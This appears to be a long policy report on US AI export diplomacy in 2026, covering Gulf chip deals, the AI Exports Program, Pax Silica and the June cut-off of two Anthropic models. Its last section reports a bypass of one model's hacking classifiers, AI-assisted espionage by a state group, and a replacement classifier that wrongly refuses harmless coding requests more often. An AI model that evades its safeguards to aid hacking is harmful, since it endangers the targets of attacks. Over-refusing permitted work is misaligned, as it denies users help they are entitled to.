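The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against the Gulf monarchies. Data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates were among its first targets. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in July, when Iranian missiles hit the company's sites in Bahrain again. In a video, Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened the Stargate campus.

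The war took away much of the Gulf's speed advantage. Just Security draws on a model of data-centre costs that puts the average time to connect a 100-megawatt site before the war at about 22 months in the Emirates, compared with two years in the United States. A six-month delay would make the Emirates slower. If construction costs other than computing equipment also rise by 10%, and war insurance costs 0.5% of invested capital a year, returns in the model are lower in the Emirates than in the United States.

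Some observers had thought that the Gulf states invested in American AI to secure US military support, in the belief that the United States would protect a country that housed its companies' most valuable machines. On this view, the receiving states were trying to bind the leader. The war showed the drawback, because American data centres in the Gulf gave Iran targets that were easier to reach than the United States.

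### The exemption of July 2026 and its expiry date

In July 2026 BIS replaced licensing for the main Emirati buyers with a list of approved recipients. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced chips without a licence. So can G42, Core42 and eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, still need a licence, though BIS promises to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips, and it also eases exports of military equipment and commercial satellites.

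BIS cited the UAE's improved export controls and its help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the change to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. TNW relays a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began. If so, Washington's wartime need for a Gulf ally gave Abu Dhabi leverage of its own, which it used to ask for chips.

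The rule's approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and if they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again. The rule does not define an American company. Just Security cites reports of an Emirati promise that American investors would own most of G42, and TNW describes a later Bloomberg report of exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. G42 declined to comment on the talks. Another option is to set up a new company in the United States.

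TNW's claim that American ownership would turn a licence that needs renewing into a property right seems too strong. The eight American companies' permission has no expiry date, but it too depends on a list that BIS can amend. G42 would no longer face a renewal deadline, but BIS would still regulate it, and its new owners would be within reach of American courts. Abu Dhabi would also have to give up control of its national AI company to secure chips for it, a bigger concession than replacing Huawei servers.

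A deadline without a limit on quantity also gives G42 a reason to buy as many chips as it can before April 2027, because Washington could not switch off chips G42 had already received. Nvidia's production and the pace of construction limit how many G42 can buy by then.

### Chips announced, licensed and installed

By late 2026, the number of chips in use was still far from the 2025 totals. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, has finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts and is commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. In February, EnterpriseAM expected Stargate to come online in the third quarter. At Just Security's ratio, the two buildings could hold about 70,000 Blackwell chips, twice the number G42 was licensed for in November 2025.

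The July exemption did not cover Saudi Arabia, and Humain still needs licences. In October, Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of new Nvidia capacity, with the first installations due before the end of the year. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) estimates that 84 megawatts would amount to about 27,000 chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer will use 50 of those megawatts.

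| Recipient | Announced or sought | Licensed | Delivered or running |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents (November 2025); no licence or quantity limit from July 2026 to April 2027 | First batch by May 2026, number undisclosed; buildings for 200 megawatts in commissioning |
| American companies in the Emirates | Most of the remaining 400,000 a year | Chips worth tens of billions of dollars (autumn 2025); eight companies exempt since July 2026 | No public total; Amazon's servers offline from March until at least July 2026 |
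| Humain | 600,000 over three years; 27,000 more announced in October 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents (November 2025) | Some Blackwells from December 2025; AMD systems running by August 2026, number undisclosed |

Aleria, an Emirati company smaller than G42, also buys Nvidia chips. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) describes the company's expansion, which also includes a data centre in the United States.

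Saudi Arabia is building power capacity before it has permission to buy all the chips that would use it. On 8 November 2026, Humain signed two loans with the National Infrastructure Fund. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), one provides up to $293 million for chips that use about 25 megawatts, and the other provides up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve 1 gigawatt, enough for forty times as much computing. If the licences are slow, the kingdom will be paying for idle power lines, which gives American officials some leverage in the next round.

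### What Washington got for the chips

American pressure and the promise of American technology clearly helped to get Huawei out of G42's data centres. But G42 had done this by April 2024, under a different US president and a year before the large agreements, so it cannot count as a concession made in exchange for them. The later concessions were mostly information and money.

The monitoring is probably the most valuable of these. The United States has no comparable view into most foreign data centres, and G42 had little reason to offer one unless it needed chips. The monitoring's value depends on whether it works and continues. Just Security points out that the July exemption dropped the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. G42 may keep the monitoring in place anyway because it wants a renewal in April 2027, but that motive would disappear if Washington made the exemption permanent.

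The investment is harder to attribute to the chips. Gulf funds were investing in the United States before they bought any Blackwell chips, and BIS values Emirati direct investment there at over $1 trillion. Some of the $1.4 trillion would surely have come without an agreement. In July 2026 the Emirati trade minister said that his country was ahead of schedule, which suggests that the pledge was not very hard to meet. Military cooperation is also hard to attribute to the chips, because Iran was attacking the Emirates and they had strong reasons of their own to help.

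Just Security concludes that the July rule brought no visible new security commitment and no visible concession on China or Russia. The main exception is the promise about G42's ownership, which remains unfulfilled.

Some critics look for the explanation in private interests. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency venture of the Trump family, shortly before President Trump returned to office. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee count at least ten later policy actions that benefited the Emirates, and say these raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Helberg denied that the purchase had bought access, saying the administration wants to export AI chips anyway. TNW notes that nobody has found improper conduct. The suspicion still matters for the bargain because if other governments believe that access depends on personal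 ties to one president, they will expect the terms to change when he leaves. The Emirates have reason to worry about this too.

### Dealings with China

Emirati officials say they are fully committed to their choice. "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying, we're doubling down on it," Ambassador Al Otaiba said in May 2026. The UAE had joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, that January, according to its embassy.

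G42 changed its equipment, and Helberg testified that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough checks, the company had also cut its ties with China. Doubts about G42's past remain. The newsletter The Bismarck Cables (2026) states that US intelligence once flagged the company for supplying American technology that improved Chinese missiles, and Just Security mentions reported ties to Huawei as a likely reason for the State Department's caution in 2025. Neither source shows that G42 was sending chips or computing power to China in 2026.

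The Emirati state has kept its wider relationship with China. The known conditions bind companies that receive American chips, so a ministry can buy Chinese telecoms equipment, or a state fund can invest in a Chinese developer, without breaching any published condition. As under the Diffusion Rule, the state can hedge between the United States and China even if its main AI company is fully aligned with the United States. That makes the exclusivity condition easier to accept, which may be why G42 accepted it.

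Gulf investors have also put money into French suppliers. MGX has increased its investment in a Paris data centre anchored by Mistral, the French AI developer, and Saudi Aramco has invested in the French quantum computing company Pasqal. Just Security interprets these investments as signs of an interest in keeping options outside both the American and Chinese systems. The investors may simply expect good returns, but a stake in Mistral would be useful to a government that lost its American supplier.

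### Realignment or a loss of control

Supporters of the agreements see a swing state moving into the American camp. Egan argues that China will eventually have enough chips to export, so the United States should establish its technology abroad while it still leads. A Gulf state that runs its government on American chips and clouds would find it expensive to switch later. Egan adds that safeguards must ensure that Gulf states do not overtake the United States in compute, a condition that supporters sometimes omit.

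They are unlikely to do so at the volumes announced. If all 500,000 chips a year were GB300s, they would equal about 1.9 million H100s. At the growth rate that Stanford HAI reports, the world would add about 39 million H100 equivalents in a year. The Emirates would receive around 5% of the new compute, and G42 only about 1% if it got the one-fifth share it sought. Five per cent is a lot for a small country, and enough to train strong models if its owners used it together, but most of it would belong to American companies.

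This reassurance has been weaker since July 2026, when G42 became free to buy any number of chips. Critics add that the compute is in a region under missile attack, in a state whose interests differ from America's, and that Washington has given up its best means of supervision. Just Security warns that the old limits on Chinese customers were in the export licences and ended with them.

BIS has since closed much of that gap, at least in its written rules. Morrison Foerster explain that BIS placed the November 2026 control on data centres with Chinese customers in part 744 of the export regulations. The July exemption states that the requirements in that part remain in force. G42 can therefore buy chips freely, but it needs permission to rent more than about 200 GB300s' worth of compute to Chinese companies. The remaining disagreement is about how to detect hidden customers, who do not apply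 for licences. For detection, the common operating picture matters more than the country's position on any list.

The two sides also disagree about how badly Washington needed to make concessions. Huawei had too few chips to fill a 5-gigawatt campus, so the Gulf's alternative to American chips was poor in 2025 and probably still was in 2026. The United States could have demanded more, such as a permanent right to inspect, before it gave up licensing. A supporter could answer that a leader which demands everything it can get will drive buyers to build alternatives, as Clayton and colleagues predict, and that generosity to a useful ally earns loyalty. But generosity reassures an ally only if it looks likely to last. The exemption that gives G42 plenty of chips now expires after nine months and came out of a war and private approaches to the White House, so it offers little certainty about 2028.

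Just Security predicts that Israel, Saudi Arabia and the rest of the Gulf will ask for the same terms the Emirates received. If Washington agrees, it gives up licensing as a bargaining tool in a large part of the region. If it refuses, Saudi Arabia will have pledged money and built power lines in return for a lower status than the Emirates have.

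## Selling the whole stack: the American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

The Gulf states bargained for chips one agreement at a time. Since President Trump issued Executive Order 14320 in July 2025, Washington has also tried to bind states through inducements. American companies offer a complete AI system, the government helps sell it, and the buyer finds it harder to switch as its data, software and staff adapt to it. One aim of the order, as quoted by CyberScoop, is to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". American policy is also to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, according to an October 2025 notice in the Federal Register.

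### What goes into a package

The order created the American AI Exports Program. (By November 2026 the administration was calling it the American SI Exports Program, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Companies form a consortium and propose a full-stack package, which covers every layer of an AI system. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists five layers:

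- hardware and related infrastructure, such as chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services;
- systems for processing and labelling data;
- AI models;
- security for the models and the systems around them;
- applications for particular uses, such as health care, farming or government administration.

A consortium must be able to supply all five, though a customer may buy only some of them. Because cloud services count as hardware, a consortium can qualify without selling chips. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package from the business software company Salesforce that runs on the company's own cloud, so a government that bought it would own none of the machines. Informatica handles the data, and the AI agents use models from Salesforce or other companies.

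### Who may supply it

An American company with no foreign parent must lead each consortium, and the largest supplier in each layer must be a member. Foreign companies may join, but those from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China, may not take part even as subcontractors or local installers. The consortium must disclose any hardware that comes from them.

The call presumes that hardware meets its American-content test if at least 51% of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. That is demanding for AI equipment. Suppose a package's hardware is worth $100 million, including $70 million of chips made in Taiwan with Korean memory. Even if everything else were fully American, $21 million of the chips' price would have to count as American to reach 51%. But Commerce asks only for reasonable efforts, and a package that falls short may still qualify. The test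 helps American factories more than it helps bind other states, and it could make binding them harder if it made packages more expensive.

For models, ownership matters more than where a model was developed. Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that holds the rights to it. An open-weight model also qualifies if an American-owned company deploys, adapts and supports it. A French open-weight model could therefore qualify, but Alibaba's Qwen could not.

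In exceptional cases a foreign company may supply the models or the largest share of the hardware as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in packages for its home country. Mistral, for example, could supply closed models in a package for France but not in one for Morocco. The exception is a concession to governments that want their own AI industry, but it doesn't help that industry win customers abroad.

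All these limits apply to the sellers. The call does not require buyers to use American products exclusively, whereas the Diffusion Rule expected approved companies to do without Chinese AI chips. A ministry could buy an American package one year and a Chinese one the next without breaking the programme's terms, although an export licence for a particular shipment might still forbid it.

### What a chosen package gets

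Commerce consults the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office, then decides whether a package serves the national interest. It uses no fixed score and sets no limit on how many packages it approves. An applicant has a stronger case if buyers in its target market are undecided between American and Chinese technology and American officials could sway them, but Commerce may approve a package for any market.

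American officials present a menu of designated packages to foreign governments and companies. Sellers of these packages may also get priority when they apply for export licences or federal finance. The finance tools listed in the October 2025 notice include loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and money for feasibility studies. Designation does not guarantee finance or a licence. Commerce refers the seller to a lending agency, which applies its usual rules.

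The licence priority matters more in some countries than in others. Commerce announced the first packages on 16 November 2026, the same day that BIS filed the rule requiring chip licences for Malaysia and four other countries. Priority could save months for a Malaysian company that wants to own its chips. Part of the benefit of choosing an official American package is therefore a shorter wait under a licensing requirement that Washington had just created.

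### Seventy-eight applications and 33 packages

Companies could apply from 1 April to 30 June 2026, and the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications. Under the call's timetable, the last applicants should have had an answer by late September. The first designations came about eight weeks later, nearly sixteen months after the executive order.

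Commerce named 33 consortia. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) finds that only 19 different companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, and notes that selection brings government support but no export contract. The November announcements don't report any sales.

A second route opened on 30 November for consortia that form around a particular foreign deal. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) had explained in March that these "on-demand" consortia need only cover the layers the deal requires. This route may be more useful than the first, since few governments replace every layer at once. It also moves away from selling a whole stack, because a buyer that takes one layer can fill the others with whatever it likes.

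The biggest sales still seem to come from bargaining between governments. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement with Qatar's government, also from November, that allows exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars.

Winter-Levy and Tawil argue in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that the programme should serve as economic statecraft rather than merely approve deals companies would pursue anyway. The November list does little to address this concern. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, and Microsoft has little need for an embassy to introduce it. Official help probably matters more to a smaller company, or in a country where the Chinese government is lobbying for a Chinese bid. With 33 overlapping packages, officials will have to choose where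 to focus their effort, and the call leaves that choice open.

### How a buyer becomes locked in

A buyer is locked in when switching to a competitor's better offer would cost more than it is worth. Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, in *Information Rules* (1999), a book on the economics of technology markets, observe that this cost changes with time. It falls as equipment ages, because the owner will soon have to replace it anyway. With data and training, the cost rises each year, because the customer has more data to convert and its staff have more to unlearn. On this reasoning, a package that includes data systems and applications should bind a state for longer than a shipment of chips.

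Most of the difficulty in switching chips lies in the software. Engineers who want the best performance write code for one maker's hardware, and code tuned for Nvidia's chips will not run on Huawei's without changes and a lot of testing. A ministry that only runs a popular open-weight model has much less work to do, because the supplier or the model's developer may already have converted the code. AI coding tools, including American ones, are also likely to make such conversions cheaper, which would help customers switch away from American chips.

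Moving data takes time even when nothing goes wrong. A health service would need about 93 days to send 10 petabytes of scans and records over a line running at its full speed of 10 gigabits a second. It would also have to rebuild the rules on who may see which record and check the result before doctors relied on it.

Standards and contracts can also tie buyers to American suppliers. The call asks consortia to follow American cybersecurity standards "or comparable frameworks". Non-American suppliers can meet these public standards too, so the standards bind a buyer only if it writes American certification into its own procurement rules. A long contract with a minimum yearly payment binds the buyer more firmly, though it ends on a known date. The call also invites applicants to include staff training and name local partners, who may later defend the arrangement because their business depends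 on it. Hirschman similarly described how firms that depended on trade with Germany in the 1930s became a lobby for good relations with it.

| Layer | What the buyer would have to replace | How hard it is to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Instructions and tests; any version the developer has adapted for the buyer | Usually easy |
| Chips | The machines, and code written for them | Moderate if the buyer runs standard models; hard if it trains its own; easier as the chips age |
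| Data systems | Formats, access rules, connections to other records | Hard, and harder each year |
| Security | Logins and monitoring across every system | Hard, because the parts depend on one another |
| Applications | Staff habits, procedures, stored work | Hardest in large institutions |

The United States can cut a customer off from models faster than from any other layer of the stack, as the events of June 2026 showed. But models are also the easiest layer for the customer to replace, so American leverage there may not last long. A tax office that runs on an American company's applications is unlikely to lose them overnight, but it might need years to replace them.

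The invented numbers from the theory of leverage can illustrate how lock-in affects the choice to sign. The leader's supply is worth 100 to a state and the rival's is worth 60. Suppose also that once the state has adopted the American system, switching would reduce the value of the rival's supply by 25. Before signing, the state would accept conditions that reduced the value of the leader's supply by up to 40. Afterwards, switching would leave it with only 35, so it would accept a reduction of up to 65.

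A careful government will work this out in advance. It will also see that its standby supplier has become less useful, because in a cut-off it would have to pay the 25 as well. With a cut-off risk of p, its expected payoffs are

- 90 − 100p if it aligns;
- 84 − 65p if it hedges;
- 60 if it goes to the rival at the outset.

The state now aligns at risks up to about 0.17, instead of 0.10, so lock-in discourages hedging among states that mostly trust Washington. But it leaves for the rival once the risk passes 0.37, down from 0.60, so states that distrust Washington have more reason to refuse the package in the first place.

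### Pax Silica

While the exports programme looks for customers, Pax Silica, a coalition the State Department launched in December 2025, is mainly about the materials and machines that AI depends on. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) describes the coalition's purpose as strengthening supply chains for AI technology, chips, critical raw materials and energy, in the hope of relying less on China.

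*EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Financial Times count of 24 members after a June 2026 summit in Washington. Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, Finland and Sweden were already members. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined around the summit, and Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were due to follow that week. Some of these countries matter more as suppliers than as customers, such as the Netherlands, which has ASML, and Chile and Argentina, which mine lithium.

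The European Commission says the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding. In August the State Department added a more practical measure, which PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) describes as a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies.

Membership in Pax Silica does not entitle a country to American chips. The United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, but G42 still needed licences until July. Singapore was among the first to sign, and in November BIS named it as one of five countries where chips were likely to be diverted. Officials decide on supply through export controls, and signing the declaration may help a country's case but does not guarantee approval.

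### The EU signs without a guarantee

France resisted the EU's joining Pax Silica for months. Tao, citing Euronews, reports that France called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners 2026), an article for the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that France gave way after informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American chip controls, such as those on ASML's machines.

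The EU also asked for guarantees of future access to advanced American chips and AI models. Reiners says this request mattered most to Roberto Viola, the senior Commission official who went to Washington to sign, but he came home without even an informal guarantee. The cut-off of Anthropic's models earlier the same month made the lack of one harder to overlook.

Washington could give the assurance over ASML without losing any power it already had, because it concerned something Europe controls, whereas a guarantee of supply would have limited what American officials could do. The EU had some leverage to ask for a guarantee, since the United States wants European help against China's hold on critical minerals. It signed without one, perhaps because a non-binding declaration had few downsides and staying out would have gained it nothing.

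The EU kept building alternatives. EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026) reports that the Commission is advancing plans for up to seven AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for AI, and should choose in early 2027 which companies will build them. The gigafactories would probably still run on American-designed chips, so they would protect Europe much better against losing a cloud account than against a halt in chip exports. By November, an American attempt to upgrade the alliance had met resistance in Europe, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

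Jacob Helberg, who designed Pax Silica, replied to Europe's plans in a State Department blog post. According to Reiners, Helberg dismissed digital sovereignty, the aim of controlling one's own technology, as backward and counterproductive. The economic argument for his view is serious. Europe would spend large sums to reproduce what it could buy, its companies would use weaker tools in the meantime, and the result might still depend on Nvidia and TSMC.

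Reiners objects that Helberg never addressed why Europeans want sovereignty. He says Washington expects loyalty to an American-dominated system while keeping the right to use that dominance when it suits. He doesn't share the worst European fears. He sees the June cut-off as a hasty response to an alleged way around a model's safeguards, made with the only legal tool officials had. An administration that wanted to coerce its allies, he says, could find ways that do less harm to its own companies. But he thinks these fears now shape European policy, and he proposes that the United States guarantee access.

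He also points out that the administration loosened chip controls on China in 2025, arguing that denial would hand the market to Huawei. If that reasoning holds for a rival, it ought to hold for allies who are looking for other suppliers for the same reason. Washington may think it can be less accommodating to Europe, which has no equivalent of Huawei already making chips in quantity. That would be a fair judgement about chips, but it would be risky to apply it to models because Europeans can already download a substitute.

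### Whether subsidy binds better than the threat of denial

If the leader adds a subsidy worth 10 to the package in the example, a state that hedges gets 94 − 65p, so it turns to the rival only when the risk passes 0.52 instead of 0.37. Unlike an exclusivity condition, the subsidy drives no state away. But it doesn't reduce hedging, because the state receives it whether or not it keeps a standby supplier. The state still starts to hedge at a risk of about 0.17. The leader also pays every buyer, including the many that would have bought without the subsidy, which is a version of Winter-Levy and Tawil's complaint.

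A credible guarantee would do more. If it lowered a state's estimate of the risk from 0.20 to 0.05, the state's best payoff would rise by 14, from 71 to 85, and a standby supplier would no longer be worth paying for. The guarantee would require no US spending, but it would limit Washington's freedom to restrict supply to coerce other states or respond to an emergency. Washington declined to give up that freedom when the EU signed. A guarantee would also be hard to make credible, because no administration can easily bind the next one, and one with a broad security exception would not have prevented the cut-off of June 2026.

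Buyers see the inducement and the threat together, because the same department offers the packages, reviews the licences and can restrict a customer at short notice. A government considering a ten-year system for its hospitals has to weigh both, and generous terms at the start will not reassure it much that it will still have access in the seventh year.

Cheap finance can also lower the effective price only modestly. Suppose an American agency lends $1 billion for a package at 5%, over five years with equal yearly repayments, when the buyer would otherwise pay 8%. The saving is worth about $78 million today, equivalent to a discount of roughly 8%. That could decide a close contest between two data centres, but it won't offset a large gap in the cost of running models. Reiners describes Chinese open-weight models as comparable in performance to American ones and much cheaper to run.

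How much this matters depends on the model's share of the package's cost. If that share is 20%, and a Chinese model does the job for a quarter of the price, the buyer saves 15% of the total, about twice what the loan is worth. The buyer can run the Chinese model on rented American compute and still keep its data and security with American companies. A consortium can't offer that combination, because the call excludes Chinese models, but it can compete for the same customer with an American open-weight model.

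## Access to models: the June 2026 cut-off and the trusted-partner idea

Washington can withdraw the model faster than any other layer of an American AI package. On 12 June 2026 it forced the withdrawal of two of Anthropic's models, which cut off all users, including Americans and allies. It lifted the order 18 days later. Meanwhile, officials and allied leaders were discussing whether "trusted partners" abroad could keep access when others lost it.

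### Control over a running model

A customer that uses a closed model over the internet sends each request to a data centre, where the developer's software checks the account, runs the model and returns the answer. The developer can refuse any request, so it can cut off a single person, company or country within minutes. A chip exporter has to decide whether to supply a customer before the chip ships, and usually can't see what the chip is doing afterwards.

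A developer can also sell one model in two tiers, with different limits on what customers can do with it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models in the June order, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers detect and block requests to Fable that look like hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to selected organisations.

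Running the model also lets the developer watch its customers. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. The developer therefore has both of the powers Farrell and Newman describe, to watch a network and to shut others out of it, and its government could use them through the developer.

A customer that loses access to a model keeps the answers and software it has already obtained but has no copy of the model to run. A state with its own chips instead falls behind gradually, over years.

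A developer can control access only as precisely as it can identify its users. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so an order about foreigners also cut off Americans.

### The months before the order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a preview of Mythos could exploit flaws in major operating systems by itself. Through Project Glasswing, it shared the preview with 50 organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the White House opposed a plan to add 70 more, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough compute to serve everyone. Officials were therefore trying to influence access to the model before they invoked any legal power over it.

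Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had retaliated by blacklisting it.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and cyber security. Under the order, security agencies set a classified test for which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to show such a model to the government for up to 30 days before they give it to trusted partners, whom the government and the developer choose together. A rejected draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The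 order expressly disclaims any intention to create mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), but ten days after it was signed the Commerce Department imposed a mandatory licence on one company.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released both models on 9 June, Fable to the public and Mythos to Glasswing partners. American and British government testers had spent weeks trying to break Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release.

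At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. Anthropic disputed the decision in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) but said it was switching both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, more than 80 cyber-security executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick that weekend to reverse the order, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders.

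G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, delegates discussed with Lutnick whether a few trusted partners could be exempt from the ban. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) quotes a diplomat saying these partners could be countries or companies. The matter was pressing for Europe because no European bank had Mythos even before the order, and the EU wanted access to study what the model might do to its banks and networks.

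French President Emmanuel Macron called the ban a "strictly nationalist" reaction, though he welcomed Washington's recognition that such models could be dangerous. Newsday (2026) reports that he warned that American AI companies could lose value if access went on and off like a light switch, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney cited the episode as a warning about relying on American technology, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. The leaders' joint statement asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. On access, Macron said only that he expected progress in the coming weeks.

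Lutnick granted the first exemptions on 26 June in a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter let a list of named organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos without a licence. Lutnick also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and kept the right to change the list "at any time". Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, report that the list covered more than 100 US institutions. Fable remained unavailable. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, probably because it had few users and Anthropic knew who they were.

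On the same day, OpenAI said that, under pressure from the administration, it would release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group the government had vetted. OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method of bypassing Fable's safeguards in over 99% of cases, but also refuses harmless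 coding requests more often. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

### Competing explanations

In his first letter Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He had some grounds for worry, because in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. But officials already knew of that danger when Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, so it does not explain why they acted three days later.

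The immediate cause seems to have been a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the method gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and repair it.

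Anthropic later tested other models on the same task, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, foreign intelligence services could get from a Chinese developer whatever the order denied them, at least by this method. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but others can repeat the test. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. A defender of the order could reply that officials had to decide before anyone had made these comparisons, and that a bypass found within three days suggested that worse ones would follow.

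The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* gives a different reason, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. This would fit the letter's wording about foreign intelligence better than the Amazon report does. But a new classifier on Fable would do nothing about stolen access to Mythos, so this reason would not explain why the controls ended when they did. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the role of the alleged Chinese link was still unclear at that point.

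Some observers suspected that the order against Anthropic was revenge. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. OpenAI's restricted release two weeks later weakens this theory, because it shows officials were worried about more than one company. But OpenAI received only a request, not an order backed by criminal penalties like Anthropic's.

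### The legal basis and its weaknesses

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something other companies may do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce fairly often sends such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

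Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two powers he cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The export regulations also let BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but that is a weak basis for a ban that also applied to a hospital in Toronto.

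It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Under American law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner is a "deemed export", even if both parties are in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends a prompt and reads the reply never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, so the developer has released nothing. BIS's earlier opinions on rented compute support this view, as does the House's vote in January 2026 to give BIS new powers over remote access.

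Commerce could answer that access lets a foreign laboratory copy the model's abilities by collecting a huge number of its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic itself has complained of this practice, called distillation. The Harvard essay compares it to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. A skilled engineer can laboriously do this, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release of technology, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make giving access to a model one either.

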